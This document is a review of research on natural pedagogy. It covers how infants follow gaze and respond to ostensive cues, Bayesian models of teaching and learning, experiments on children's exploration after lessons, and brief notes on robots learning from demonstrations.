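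Szufnarowska and colleagues showed 22 six-month-olds 20 videos each, four for each of five conditions. Before turning to one of two toys, a woman looked at the infant, shivered with her eyes down, nodded with her eyes down, nodded while looking at the infant, or did nothing. The researchers counted each infant's first looks at the toy she had turned to and subtracted those at the other toy. Infants followed her gaze after eye contact (p = 0.022) and after shivering (p = 0.027). The two nodding conditions fell just short of significance. Infants did not follow her gaze when she had done nothing, and in that condition they had also looked at her head for about 1.2 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds in the others. The researchers concluded that anything that draws attention to a person will help an infant follow that person's gaze.

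Csibra and others objected that every infant had seen every condition, so the effect of being addressed in one video could have carried over into the next. According to Silverstein, members of the same group responded in 2018 by testing 94 infants, each of whom saw only one condition. The infants followed gaze after eye contact, after shivering and when the woman had given no cue, so the strict claim that six-month-olds follow gaze only when someone has addressed them is false. The larger sample may have picked up an effect that earlier studies were too small to detect.

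There is better support for the weaker claim that being addressed makes infants more likely to follow gaze. Hernik and Broesch tested infants of five to seven months in Vanuatu, where parents and infants spend less time face to face than in Western countries. Silverstein reports that these infants followed gaze after infant-directed speech but not after adult-directed speech, so the effect evidently doesn't require a Western upbringing. But infant-directed speech may also be better at getting an infant's attention, so this study can't separate the effect of being addressed from the effect of paying attention any better than the original study could.

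Ishikawa, Senju and colleagues (2022), in *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts*, again compared eye contact with shivering, and also varied whether a woman's gaze reliably predicted where an object would appear. Their 41 infants, aged six to nine months, first saw her look to one side of a screen. An object then appeared on that side for about half of the infants and always on the opposite side for the others. She then looked at one of two toys after making eye contact, after shaking her head with her eyes closed (the shivering condition), or after keeping still with her eyes closed. The table below shows how often the infants followed her gaze, with chance at 50%.

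| What the woman did first | She had been reliable | She had been unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Made eye contact | 67% | 65% |
| Shook her head, eyes closed | 61% | 47% |
| Kept still, eyes closed | 60% | 48% |

This time infants were more likely to follow the woman's gaze after eye contact than after shivering. They also followed the gaze of a reliable woman who had given no signal, but followed an unreliable woman's gaze only after eye contact. The researchers measured heart rate as an index of arousal. It rose slightly after eye contact and when the woman had been reliable, and infants were more likely to follow her gaze on trials where it rose more. Once the researchers took heart rate into account, neither eye contact nor reliability had any further effect. They suggest that the rise reflects an expected reward, and that infants follow gaze when they expect doing so to be rewarding.

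If the researchers are right, ostensive cues have no special route to gaze following and are just one of several things that make it seem worthwhile to the infant. But heart rate rose by less than one beat per minute on average after eye contact, and the researchers did not change it directly, so they cannot show that it affects gaze following. Infants might well become more aroused because they recognise that someone is talking to them.

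The conflict between these studies may also reflect how much practice the infants had had. Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, simulated an infant who repeatedly chooses between following an adult's gaze and looking at one of two objects at random. The simulated infant finds it rewarding to look at the same object as the adult. Following gaze therefore always pays, while random looking pays half the time. The value Q of an option is updated by the rule

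Q ← Q + α × S × (R × P × C − Q)

where R is the size of the reward (always 1), P is the chance of getting it (1 or 0.5) and α is a learning rate of 0.005. C stands for the strength of the adult's communicative cues and varies from 0.5 to 1.5. S is the infant's alertness, from 0 to 1. In the version that the researchers find most plausible, strong cues also raise S, so the infant learns more when the adult is communicating.

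The values settle after about 1,750 trials, and from then on the simulated infant follows gaze about 75% of the time, whether or not the adult gives a cue. If infants learn the same way, ostensive cues would matter most while they are still learning that following gaze is worthwhile. This fits the finding, cited in Ishikawa and Itakura's (2024) review *The development of social learning*, that 20-month-olds follow gaze equally well with and without eye contact. The simulation shows that infants could learn this way, but not that they do, because the researchers built in the reward for shared looking from the start.

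Following someone's gaze is weak evidence that an infant expects a referent. In a more direct test, eight-month-old infants saw a woman greet them and look behind one of two barriers. The experimenters then revealed an object behind one of the barriers, and the infants' looking suggested that they had expected it to be where she looked. Silverstein points out that this experiment had no comparison condition in which a different signal caught the infants' attention. Infants may also have learned from experience that people seldom look at empty places. So infants seem to expect something where an adult looks, but it is unclear whether this depends on the adult having addressed them.

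### Remembering what the adult pointed out

Ostensive cues might affect what infants learn more than where they look. In *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy*, 8-month-olds saw two identical events on a screen. Some infants saw a face that greeted them and turned towards one of the events, while others saw a flashing red square around that event. Both groups looked at the event for the same amount of time, but only the infants who had seen the face learned to predict where it would happen, which is hard to explain by attention alone.

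Michel and Thiele (2025), in *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues*, review two decades of experiments on how another person's gaze affects infants' memory for objects. In a typical experiment, an adult looks at an object, and the infant later sees that object again beside a new one. An infant who remembers the first object should find it less interesting and look longer at the other. The review finds that infants from four months old remember an object better when a person has looked at it. A turning car, a flashing light or the silent head movements of a robot have little or no such effect. One team found the effect in 12-month-olds with a robot, but only after the robot had addressed them by name and talked about the toy.

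The results for eye contact are mixed. In live sessions, infants of seven and nine months remembered an object better if the adult had made eye contact first, but infants of five and twelve months did not. In experiments with nine-month-olds, a woman on screen looked at the infant before turning to a toy, sometimes with head-shaking, beeps or infant-directed speech as well. Infants followed her gaze in all conditions but remembered the toy better only after infant-directed speech. When mothers played more freely with their nine-month-olds, it made no difference whether they looked at the infants, used their names and spoke in infant-directed speech. The more complex setting or the longer delay before the test may explain this.

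A study published in *Nature Communications* in July 2026, and summarised in the University of Cambridge's *Eye contact helps infants tune in to speakers brainwaves and learn language*, gives eye contact a larger role. The researchers tested 42 infants aged eight to ten months in the UK and Singapore. Each infant watched a woman on a screen speak three nonsense languages made of repeated three-syllable groups. She wore clear glasses for one language, partly shaded glasses for another and dark glasses for the third. The infants later heard phrases from these languages along with new made-up words, and their looking times showed that they had learned only the language she spoke in clear glasses. They had looked at the screen for about as long during all three languages.

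The researchers also compared the infants' brain activity with the speaker's, which they had recorded while filming her. The two were synchronised only when the infant could see her eyes clearly, and the degree of synchrony predicted learning better than the infant's brain activity alone. This extends a finding by some of the same researchers in *Speaker gaze increases information coupling between infant and adult brains* (2017). But *Ten-month-old infants’ neural tracking of naturalistic speech is not facilitated* reports that a speaker's gaze did not make infants' brain activity follow her speech more closely. The two studies used different measures, so both results could be right.

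The glasses experiment is good evidence that visible eyes can affect what infants learn even when looking time stays the same. It doesn't show that the infants understood that the woman was addressing them, or that they took what they learned to be general knowledge.

### Treating one example as general knowledge

The genericity bias most clearly separates natural pedagogy from other theories, and the main evidence for it is a 2008 experiment by Yoon, Johnson and Csibra. They reasoned that an object's appearance helps a learner recognise others of its kind, while its current location does not. An infant who expects general knowledge should therefore remember the appearance and neglect the location.

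Twenty-four nine-month-old infants watched videos of a woman with a new object just out of her reach. In the communicative videos, she looked at the infant, said "Hey baby!" in infant-directed speech and pointed to the object. In the other videos, she looked at the object, said "What's this?" in an ordinary voice and reached for it. Screens then hid the woman and the object for a few seconds. When the screens in front of the object opened, the object had been replaced with a different one, had moved, or was unchanged. Infants looked longest when the object had been replaced after the communicative videos, and when it had moved after the other videos.

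The reversal is important because greater attention alone should have improved infants' memory for both properties. Silverstein and colleagues made two preregistered attempts to reproduce it. They analysed data from 24 of the 42 infants tested in the first attempt and 24 of the 79 in the second. The second attempt followed advice from Csibra, who pointed out differences from the original procedure and an error in the published account of how long the screens stayed closed.

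In the first attempt, infants' first looks were longer when the object was different than when nothing had changed, whether or not the woman had addressed them. In the second, they showed no sign of noticing either kind of change, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The table, based on Silverstein's summary of what participants appeared to remember, compares these attempts with the original and three related studies, one of infants by Okumura and colleagues and two of adults by Marno and colleagues.

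| Study | Participants | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, 2008 | 24 infants | Location | Appearance |
| Marno and colleagues, 2014 | 24 adults | Both | Appearance |
| Marno and colleagues, 2016 | 80 adults | Both | Appearance |
| Okumura and colleagues, 2016 | 28 infants | Both | Appearance |
| Silverstein, first attempt | 24 infants | Appearance | Appearance |
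| Silverstein, second attempt | 24 infants | Neither | Neither |

The three related studies suggest that communication makes people forget where an object was, without improving their memory for what it looked like. A friendly face that distracts people from the location would have the same effect. Silverstein's results are not decisive, because the samples were small and the second attempt lost 70% of its infants, mostly because they looked away while the screens were closed. The original study lost 57%. Silverstein also changed some details, such as making the pointing and the reaching last equally long. In the original videos Silverstein saw, the woman pointed for 6.8 seconds but reached for only 4.5. But if small changes like these remove the effect, it is too fragile to support a general theory of how infants learn.

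The other main evidence comes from a well-known mistake infants make in the A-not-B task. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in container A, and the infant finds it there. The adult then hides it in container B in full view, and the infant still searches in A. Psychologists have traditionally explained this as a failure of memory or self-control. In 2008, József Topál and colleagues had an adult hide the toy without looking at or speaking to the infant, and 10-month-olds made far fewer errors. They proposed that infants normally take the hiding as a lesson, such as "this toy belongs in container A", and act on it even after seeing the toy go elsewhere. Gergely, in *György Gergely on genericity*, calls this the "illusion of being taught".

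This explanation is hard to reconcile with the memory experiment. If being addressed makes infants neglect an object's location, they should also do badly when the toy is in container A. Silverstein raises this problem and also asks why the infants would learn something about the container instead of the toy. A computer model by Spencer, Dineva and Smith reproduced the errors through a simpler mechanism, in which social cues draw the infant's attention away from where the toy went. Communication affects the error, but this doesn't show that infants think they are learning a rule.

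The bias can be tested more directly by checking whether infants apply what they have learned to new people or objects. Csibra and Gergely cite a conference poster reporting one such experiment with 18-month-olds. When an adult showed the infants directly that she liked one object and disliked another, they expected other people to feel the same way, but when they only observed her reactions, they took the preferences to be her own. This is better evidence for the bias than the memory study because the infants generalised what the adult had communicated to them.

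A test of what children pass on gave the theory less support. Silverstein and colleagues reasoned that if children regard what they are taught as important cultural knowledge, they should prefer to teach it to someone else. But the two-year-olds in their experiments tended to pass on the simpler action rather than the one an adult had taught them.

Even if infants do generalise more when someone addresses them, they might not need a special bias to do so. In a comment on Gergely's article, Dan Sperber gives the example of a local who points at the clouds as a tourist sets off for a walk. The tourist had already seen the clouds, but now assumes they matter and concludes that it may rain. Sperber suggests that infants likewise assume that anyone who addresses them has something relevant to convey, and that they favour a general interpretation because general knowledge is especially useful to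 them. Davie Yoon, the first author of the memory study, replied that the existing data were not enough to decide between the two accounts. The genericity bias is therefore the least secure of the three claims, although the experiment with 18-month-olds suggests it is worth testing further.

### Whether infants learn to be taught

Heyes proposes that children's receptivity to teaching comes mostly from experience. Infants are born with a liking for faces, voices and responsive company, which evolved for social bonding and social learning in general. As they grow up among people who look at them, talk to them and show them things, ordinary learning turns these preferences into a readiness to be taught. Heyes calls this account cultural pedagogy. She agrees with Csibra and Gergely that teaching matters for the survival of human skills, but disagrees that infants inherit a set of adaptations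 for it.

The evidence on gaze supports part of this account. Ishikawa and colleagues cite an experiment in which 4-month-olds followed a person's gaze more after a rewarding animation had appeared each time they did so. But Ishikawa and Itakura's review cites several studies that found no link between how well infants choose whom to learn from and how good they are at other kinds of learning. This is evidence against the idea that general learning explains everything, but it is weak because the samples were small. The Vanuatu result doesn't settle the matter, because infants there still get some face-to-face attention, just less of it.

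If teaching occurs only in some societies, natural pedagogy is unlikely to be an evolved human trait. Many anthropologists have held that small-scale societies do very little active teaching and that children there learn mostly by watching and joining in. Csibra and Gergely reply that this is true of lessons and verbal explanations, but not of teaching as they define it, which includes any communication that passes on general knowledge. They point out that David Lancy, who concluded that Kpelle parents in Liberia do not teach their children directly, also recorded demonstrations, training and corrections. Researchers in rural Nigeria found no teaching, but they did see carers sometimes show infants how to do things. Csibra and Gergely think the right comparison is with other species. Adult meerkats give their pups dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, but no non-human animal is known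 to communicate general facts about a kind of thing.

This defence makes it plausible that people teach in every society, but largely because its definition of teaching includes brief demonstrations. It doesn't show that such demonstrations are common enough for children to depend on. Michel and Thiele report that 9-month-olds in Germany remembered an object better after watching two adults make eye contact with each other and look at it. Adults in Germany address babies often, yet these infants learned from an exchange in which nobody addressed them. Ostensive cues may be one good source of knowledge among several, and children in different societies may rely on them to different degrees.

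### What a machine could use

A robot can learn to find what a person is looking at without any built-in understanding of communication. Nagai and colleagues showed this in 2006 with a robot that had a camera and a simple neural network. As Silverstein describes it, a person held up an object, and the robot turned its head according to what it saw of the person. The training procedure randomly changed the network's connections only if the object did not end up in the right part of the robot's view. The robot gradually learned to follow the person's gaze, first from side to side and later up and down. Silverstein and colleagues then looked for the same order in infants and report evidence for it. But the robot's task ended once it found the object, so the experiment did not test whether a signal from the person should change what the robot learned next.

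Drawing on natural pedagogy, an engineer could try adding a signal that marks a demonstration as addressed to the robot. A button or a phrase such as "watch this" would be easier to recognise than eye contact, since people glance at robots for many reasons. The signal would matter most for a robot that learns by watching people go about their day, because when people steer a robot to record training data, their demonstrations are already meant for it.

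The other is a licence to generalise from one example. Suppose a robot sees someone tap a box and then open it. It considers two conclusions: either all boxes of this kind need a tap, or only this one does. Both predict the tap equally well, so the choice between them depends on the robot's prior. A genericity bias would be a prior that depends on whether the person was addressing the robot. With invented numbers, the probability that all such boxes need a tap might be 0.3 if the robot just happened to be watching and 0.8 if the person had said "watch this". An engineer could use such a prior whether or not infants have one. (A robot could also reason about why the teacher chose this particular example, which needs a fuller model of teaching.)

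The prior must give way to other evidence. Gergely makes the same point about infants with the example of a mother who warns her baby away from a hot stove. The baby has often seen her use the stove, so the sensible lesson is that stoves are dangerous for children, not for everyone. Suppose the robot later sees the person open a second box of the same kind without tapping it. If that would happen 10% of the time when all such boxes need a tap and 90% of the time when only the first one does, the probability of the general rule falls from 0.8 to 0.31. A robot that kept the rule anyway would make the A-not-B error. If someone said "watch this" and put the keys in a drawer for the afternoon, such a robot might put them there every day.

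A signal also shows only that a demonstration is meant for the robot, not that it is correct. Infants in the heart-rate study responded separately to eye contact and to whether the woman had been a reliable guide. Ishikawa and Itakura find that the effect of ostensive cues fades as children grow, while their preference for reliable teachers persists. In one experiment they review, 3-year-olds copied a person who used tools conventionally more than one who did not, whether or not that person had addressed them. A robot that generalises from a single demonstration would need a separate record of how often each teacher had been right.

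## What a learner can infer from a teacher's choice of example

An adult hands a child a new toy, says "watch this" and makes it squeak. The child may conclude that squeaking is all the toy does, because if it also lit up, an adult who knew that and wanted her to understand the toy would probably have shown her.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) modeled this kind of inference mathematically in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. They regard the model as compatible with the genericity bias, which acts as a prior. The model concerns the likelihood, the probability that a teacher would pick a particular example if a given hypothesis were true.

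### The model of teaching

Models of learning usually assume that examples arrive by some random process. Shafto and colleagues describe two. In weak sampling, someone picks any object and labels it correctly, as when a person explaining the word "cat" happens to point at a desk and says it isn't one. In strong sampling, the person picks at random among actual cats. Strong sampling tells the learner more, because a narrow concept has few examples and each of them is therefore more likely to come up. But in neither case does the choice depend on what the learner will make of it. A teacher's choice does:

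P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

Here h is the hypothesis the teacher knows to be true, and d is the example, or data, that the teacher shows. The equation says that teachers favour examples that leave the learner confident of the truth. The learner then reasons back from the example by Bayes' rule:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ_h′ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that the learner is considering. This is the same rule as in inverse planning, except that the demonstrator now aims to change what the learner believes.

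The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher favours better examples. At α = 0, the teacher chooses at random among all the examples that are true of h. At α = 1, the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that makes the learner twice as confident of the truth. As α grows, the teacher comes to choose only the best example, or chooses evenly among the best if there are several. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout. They point out that always choosing the best example is risky for a teacher who may have misjudged what the learner already thinks.

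Each equation depends on the other, so neither can be solved alone. One way to solve them together is to start with a demonstrator who picks examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude, then what a teacher would show that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The starting point matters because the equations can have more than one solution.

### A toy that may or may not light up

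Suppose the child thinks the toy is equally likely to only squeak or to both squeak and light up. If it only squeaks, the demonstrator can show only the squeak. If it does both, the demonstrator can show the squeak alone, the light alone, or both, and a demonstrator who picks at random will choose each option a third of the time.

A literal learner assumes that the demonstrator is just using the toy, while a pragmatic learner assumes that the demonstrator chose the demonstration in order to teach. The table shows one round of reasoning with α = 1.

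| What the demonstrator shows | Random choice if the toy does both | Literal learner's belief that it only squeaks | Teacher's choice if the toy does both | Pragmatic learner's belief that it only squeaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeak alone | 1/3 | 0.75 | 1/9 | 0.90 |
| Light alone | 1/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 0 |
| Squeak and light | 1/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 0 |

The literal learner's 0.75 is 1 / (1 + 1/3), because the squeak alone is certain if the toy only squeaks and has a probability of 1/3 if it does both. Now take a teacher whose toy does both. Showing the squeak alone would leave a literal learner only 25% confident of the truth, while either of the other demonstrations would make the learner certain. The weights are 0.25, 1 and 1, so the teacher shows the squeak alone with probability 0.25 / 2.25, or 1/9. A pragmatic learner who sees only the squeak therefore gives 1 / (1 + 1/9), or 0.90, to the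 toy that only squeaks. (The light alone counts as perfect teaching here only because the example leaves out toys that light up without squeaking.)

Both learners saw the same squeak, but the pragmatic one inferred more from it. How much more depends on α. With α = 2, the pragmatic learner's belief reaches 0.97 after one round, while with α = 0 it stays at 0.75. More rounds also strengthen the conclusion. With α = 1, the belief rises to 0.95 after the second round and 0.98 after the third, and approaches certainty with further rounds. With α = 0.5, it starts at 0.83 and never exceeds 0.87, however many rounds follow.

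The inference depends on the assumption that the teacher knows everything the toy does and is free to show all of it. If there is an even chance that the teacher has only noticed the squeak, the learner's belief that the toy only squeaks drops from 0.90 to 0.64. If the teacher certainly knows of nothing else, the belief drops to 0.5, its starting value. If a phone call interrupts a knowledgeable teacher after one function, the belief drops from 0.90 to 0.75, because the teacher might have shown the light next.

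### Adults as teachers and learners

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 undergraduates with a game about hidden rectangles. Eighteen began as teachers. They saw a rectangle on a board and marked two points to help someone else find it, and the computer showed whether each point was inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in opposite corners and outside points just beyond the edge, because these rule out the most alternatives. The undergraduates did so. After adjustment for area, corners accounted for 87% of the inside points, and the nearest of three bands around the rectangle accounted for 97% of the outside points.

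These 18 students and another 26 then saw pairs of marked points and drew the rectangle they thought a teacher had in mind. The other 29 picked their own points and found out whether each was inside. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle tended to draw it with those points in its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not. Choosing points well can greatly reduce the number a learner needs. Two well-chosen points support a good guess, whereas a learner who sees random points needs six particular ones to be certain of the rectangle.

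In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 151 adults each had to teach three short patterns of orange and green beads by making a single ten-bead necklace that contained all three. The paper's model of teaching ranks necklaces higher when a learner could misread them in fewer ways. For one set of patterns, it ranks a necklace with 13 wrong readings above another with 46. The model predicted the teachers' choices better than one that picked any valid necklace at random, and it correctly predicted that they would make simpler necklaces than chance would produce.

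Another 295 adults tried to recover the patterns from necklaces made by people, by the teaching model or at random, without knowing which was which. They recovered the most patterns from the human necklaces and the fewest from the random ones. Human teachers also seemed to expect learners to read from left to right, and adding this expectation to the model improved its fit. So the standard model explains part of how people choose examples, but it leaves out some of what they know about learners.

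The learners' results give less support to pragmatic learning. On average, learners recovered about one pattern in three, slightly fewer than a simulated literal learner. Teaching seems to have helped in this task because the examples were better, and there is little sign that learners also reasoned about why the teacher had chosen them. The rectangle game is better evidence of such reasoning, because learners in that game treated chosen points differently from points nobody chose.

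### What a lesson does to children's play

If a lesson suggests to a child that there is nothing more to find, the child should explore less afterwards. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested this with 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. Their toy, built from coloured plastic pipes, had four hidden functions. Pulling out one tube made a squeak, a concealed button switched on a light, a small pad played notes, and another tube held a mirror that reversed the child's face.

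An adult introduced a toy to 85 children in one of four ways. She told 25 of them that it was her toy and that she would show them how it worked, then made it squeak, said that this was how it worked, and made it squeak again. She gave another 20 the same lesson but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With another 20, she claimed to have just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, and repeated the squeak with surprise. With the last 20, she only looked at the toy with them. She then invited every child to play and try to work out how the toy worked.

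| Condition | Play time (seconds) | Different kinds of action | Share of play on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The children who had the lesson played for less time, tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. They also tried fewer things in the first minute alone, so they weren't just getting bored sooner. Each difference was statistically significant, but the test compared the lesson group with the average of the other groups, so it doesn't show that the lesson group differed from each of them. Play time after the lesson was close to play time after the accidental discovery.

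The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison. The adult addressed the child in the same way and used the same words about how the toy worked as in the uninterrupted lesson, so neither the ostensive cues nor the wording can explain why children explored more after the interruption. The difference fits the model, because an adult who was called away might have had more to show. But the interruption could also have distracted the children from the squeaker, and this experiment can't rule that out.

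Bonawitz and colleagues then asked whether a lesson has the same effect on a child who overhears it. According to the model, it should if the listener knows about as much as the person being taught. A teacher chooses examples to suit a particular learner. An adult learner might already know about the light, so a child listening in could infer nothing from the teacher's failure to mention it. They assigned 64 children, also aged four to six, to four groups of 16. One group had the lesson directly. Children in the other three sat about two metres away while the adult taught another child, taught their own parent, or made the toy squeak for her own amusement while talking to herself.

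| Condition | Different kinds of action | Share of play on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lesson | 3.1 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Overheard lesson to a child | 3.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Overheard lesson to a parent | 5.3 | 37% | 1.31 |
| Adult amusing herself | 5.1 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children who overheard a lesson given to another child played much like those who were taught directly, while children who overheard a lesson given to a parent played much like those who had seen no teaching. Total play time did not differ reliably this time. Children evidently don't need to be addressed for the effect to occur, which is a problem for any theory that treats ostensive cues to the child as essential. However, natural pedagogy is mostly a theory about infants, and children may learn by preschool age that lessons to other children apply to them too.

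The children may have paid less attention when the adult was talking to a parent. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule this out, but they note that children learned the squeak equally well from both overheard lessons.

The children in these experiments inferred something false because the adult knew about all four functions and deliberately showed only one. With an honest and well-informed teacher, they would have learned all four and had little left to discover. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore don't conclude that teaching is bad for children, since what children lose depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely they are to find things out alone. Some loss is unavoidable, because even an expert can't demonstrate a function that nobody has discovered yet. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that letting children explore before the lesson might reduce this loss.

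### When the child makes the discovery

A larger experiment in Hungary partly reproduced these results. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 children of the same ages with a different toy, which squeaked, lit up, raised a ladybird in a tube and showed a turtle through a periscope. In two groups of 32 children each, the adult demonstrated one function and then either told the child that this was how the toy could be played with or broke off to do something else. In two more groups of 32, the child played until they found a function themselves. The adult then briefly took the toy away and either made the same comment or just said "Super". The remaining 20 children played with no demonstration, interruption or comment.

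Children who saw a demonstration followed by the comment tried 4.4 kinds of action on average, compared with 5.8 to 6.2 in the other three experimental groups. They also found fewer of the remaining functions than children who had played without interference, although this difference narrowly missed the stricter threshold in the comparison of the four experimental groups. Play time was about the same in all conditions. The finding of narrower exploration therefore seems fairly robust, but the finding of shorter play in the first museum experiment does not.

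When children had found the function themselves, the adult's comment made them spend more of their time on it but did not clearly reduce the number of other things they tried. Zsoldos and Király take this to show that teaching and exploration complement each other. The sampling model would also predict this result, because nobody chose which function the child found first, so the child can infer little from not having seen others. However, their data contain a hint that the comment reduced exploration regardless of who had found the function. When they pooled the groups, children who heard the comment tried 5.1 kinds of action and those who did not tried 6.1.

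Younger children respond to lessons similarly. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, found that 77 two-year-olds in the United States explored a toy less after a lesson than after an interrupted lesson, an accident or no demonstration. A lesson also narrowed exploration in their second test, of 66 two-year-olds from the United States and from Yucatec Mayan families, in which children learn mainly by observation. Children apparently don't need years of schooling, or a culture in which adults teach a great deal, to respond this way.

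### Deciding whether to trust the teacher

The model assumes that the teacher knows the answer and wants to help. Real teachers are sometimes wrong, and children begin to track this early. Ishikawa and Itakura review an experiment in which eight-month-olds saw faces turn towards one of several boxes before an animal appeared. Some faces always turned towards the box where the animal then appeared, while others did so one time in four. The infants looked longer at the places the reliable faces had indicated, though they may only have learned which faces predict an event.

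Infants of 14 to 16 months also seem to consider whether an adult has been reliable. In one experiment, they watched an adult look into a container with delight, then found either a toy inside or nothing. They were later more likely to follow the gaze of an adult whose container had held a toy. Another experiment began the same way, but the adult then lit a lamp with her forehead. Infants tended to copy the head touch if she had been reliable and to use their hands if she had not. So whether an infant copies an odd action can depend on the demonstrator's past reliability, a factor missing from all three accounts of the original head-touch experiment.

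Ishikawa and Itakura cite a meta-analysis of 63 papers, with 6,525 participants, which found that children between two and five learn words selectively, though how well they do so depends on their age and the task. When informants disagree, children prefer one who has been accurate over one they have known longer.

A teacher can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by demonstrating only one function of a toy that has four. Psychologists call this a "sin of omission". *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) describes a 2014 experiment by Gweon and other colleagues in which six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teach another puppet about a toy. The teacher always demonstrated one function. Children who knew that the toy had three more rated the teacher much lower than did children whose toy had only one. When the same teacher presented a new toy, the children who had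 seen the incomplete lesson explored it more widely, apparently to compensate for anything the teacher might be leaving out again.

Gweon and Asaba tested whether younger children would judge such a teacher as harshly. Each child saw two toys and two teachers, in one of two orders, and rated each teacher's helpfulness from 0 to 20. The groups contained 28 children aged six and seven, 32 aged five and 32 aged four.

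| Age | Teacher rated first | Rating of complete lesson | Rating of incomplete lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Complete | 14.8 | 7.9 |
| 6–7 | Incomplete | 15.9 | 8.6 |
| 5 | Complete | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| 5 | Incomplete | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| 4 | Complete | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| 4 | Incomplete | 16.8 | 15.0 |

The older children marked down the incomplete lesson whether they saw it first or second. The younger ones did so only if they had already seen a complete one. A separate group of four- and five-year-olds gave a low first rating to a teacher who called a ball a "cup", so the younger children were not just being generous to whoever came first. Starting with a teacher who named objects correctly did not help them mark down the incomplete lesson either. But when four-year-olds saw both toy lessons before judging either, 23 of 32 chose the complete one as better.

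The researchers excluded 34 four- and five-year-olds from the main comparison because these children had rated the teacher who misnamed things at least as highly as one who named them correctly. Including them did not change the pattern of results.

Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children have trouble thinking, unprompted, of what else the teacher could have done. They point to a similar difficulty with language. Four-year-olds who see a sleeping cat, cow and dog accept the statement that the cat and the cow are sleeping, but reject the statement that only the cat and the cow are sleeping. Yet when an adult asks for the friend with glasses, even three-year-olds pick the face with only glasses over the one with glasses and a top hat. Children can use what a speaker left out to work out what the speaker meant well before they reliably criticise a speaker for leaving something out.

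Children also consider why a teacher left something out and how much the learner already knows. Gweon and Asaba cite work in which children aged four to six excused a teacher who had not known about the other functions. In *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, Gweon, Shafto and Schulz (2018) tested 184 children aged four to seven and found that those aged five and over preferred a teacher who showed everything when the learner was new to the material. The same demonstration wastes effort when the learner already knows most of the material.

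### Inferential social learning

Hyowon Gweon, who worked on most of these experiments with children, gives a broader account of them in *Inferential social learning* (Gweon, 2021). The paper argues that learners use an intuitive understanding of how people think, plan and act to interpret the evidence that helpful people select for them, contrary to the common view that social learning is passive copying and trusting. People use the same understanding to choose evidence that will help someone else. In a talk the year before, Gweon (2020) listed three abilities that appear early in life: learning from evidence that other people produce, judging those people by how informative they are, and producing useful evidence for others. The talk gave a central role to the expected utility of learning, meaning how much a learner would gain from a lesson, given the effort it requires.

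Vélez and Gweon (2021), in *Learning from other minds*, argue that reward-based models of social learning need to represent how people's hidden mental states cause their actions. The simulated infant that learned to follow an adult's gaze had no such representation, so it couldn't have worked out what the adult would have done if the facts had been different. A pragmatic learner has to work this out to treat a missing demonstration as evidence.

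The account connects findings that might otherwise look unrelated, such as a toddler's narrow play after a lesson and a seven-year-old's low opinion of a careless teacher. But it is much less specific than the two equations. Many different models would count as inference guided by an understanding of other people, so the individual experiments can support the account more easily than refute it.

### How much reasoning the results require

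Taken literally, the equations describe a learner who thinks about a teacher who thinks about a learner, and so on without limit. Two-year-olds seem unlikely to reason this way. Shafto and colleagues say that the model describes the answer a rational learner should reach, and that the mind may reach it without explicit recursion. Bonawitz and colleagues note that one round of this reasoning is enough to produce their prediction, and that further rounds only strengthen it. The play data can't show whether a child is 90% or 98% sure that the toy has no other functions.

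In the rectangle game, students who taught before they learned showed all three of the effects the model predicts for learners, while students who had not taught first showed only two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples suit which rectangles, and can then recall the answer instead of working it out.

Children could use an even simpler shortcut. Suppose a child has noticed that after an adult says "this is how it works" and finishes showing her, the remaining buttons seldom do anything. She will then explore less after a finished lesson than after an interrupted one, without thinking about the teacher's reasons. Four- and five-year-olds have difficulty imagining a better lesson, which makes this explanation more plausible. A child who can't easily think of what else the teacher might have shown will struggle to reason from its absence. But rating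 a teacher also requires a child to decide what "helpful" means, so children may be able to reason from what a teacher leaves out before they can rate the teacher.

Another possibility is that the children took the lesson as a rule about how to play with the toy. Zsoldos and Király mention that children may treat what an adult shows them as the proper way to use an object. A child who does this could suspect that the toy lights up and still play only with the squeaker. None of the experiments with this kind of toy measured what the children believed about its other parts, so it is hard to tell whether a child thinks there is nothing more to find or thinks she isn't meant to look.

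The overheard lessons are the best evidence against both alternatives. The adult used the same words and finished the demonstration whether she was teaching a child or a parent, so a simple rule about finished lessons or about the toy's proper use would lead to the same play in both cases. But children may have paid less attention when the adult was teaching a parent. An experimenter could test this by telling the child beforehand that the parent has never seen the toy and knows nothing about it. A child who reasons about the teacher's choice should then explore as little as after a lesson to another child, while a child who had stopped listening should explore as widely as if they hadn't been told.

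## How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

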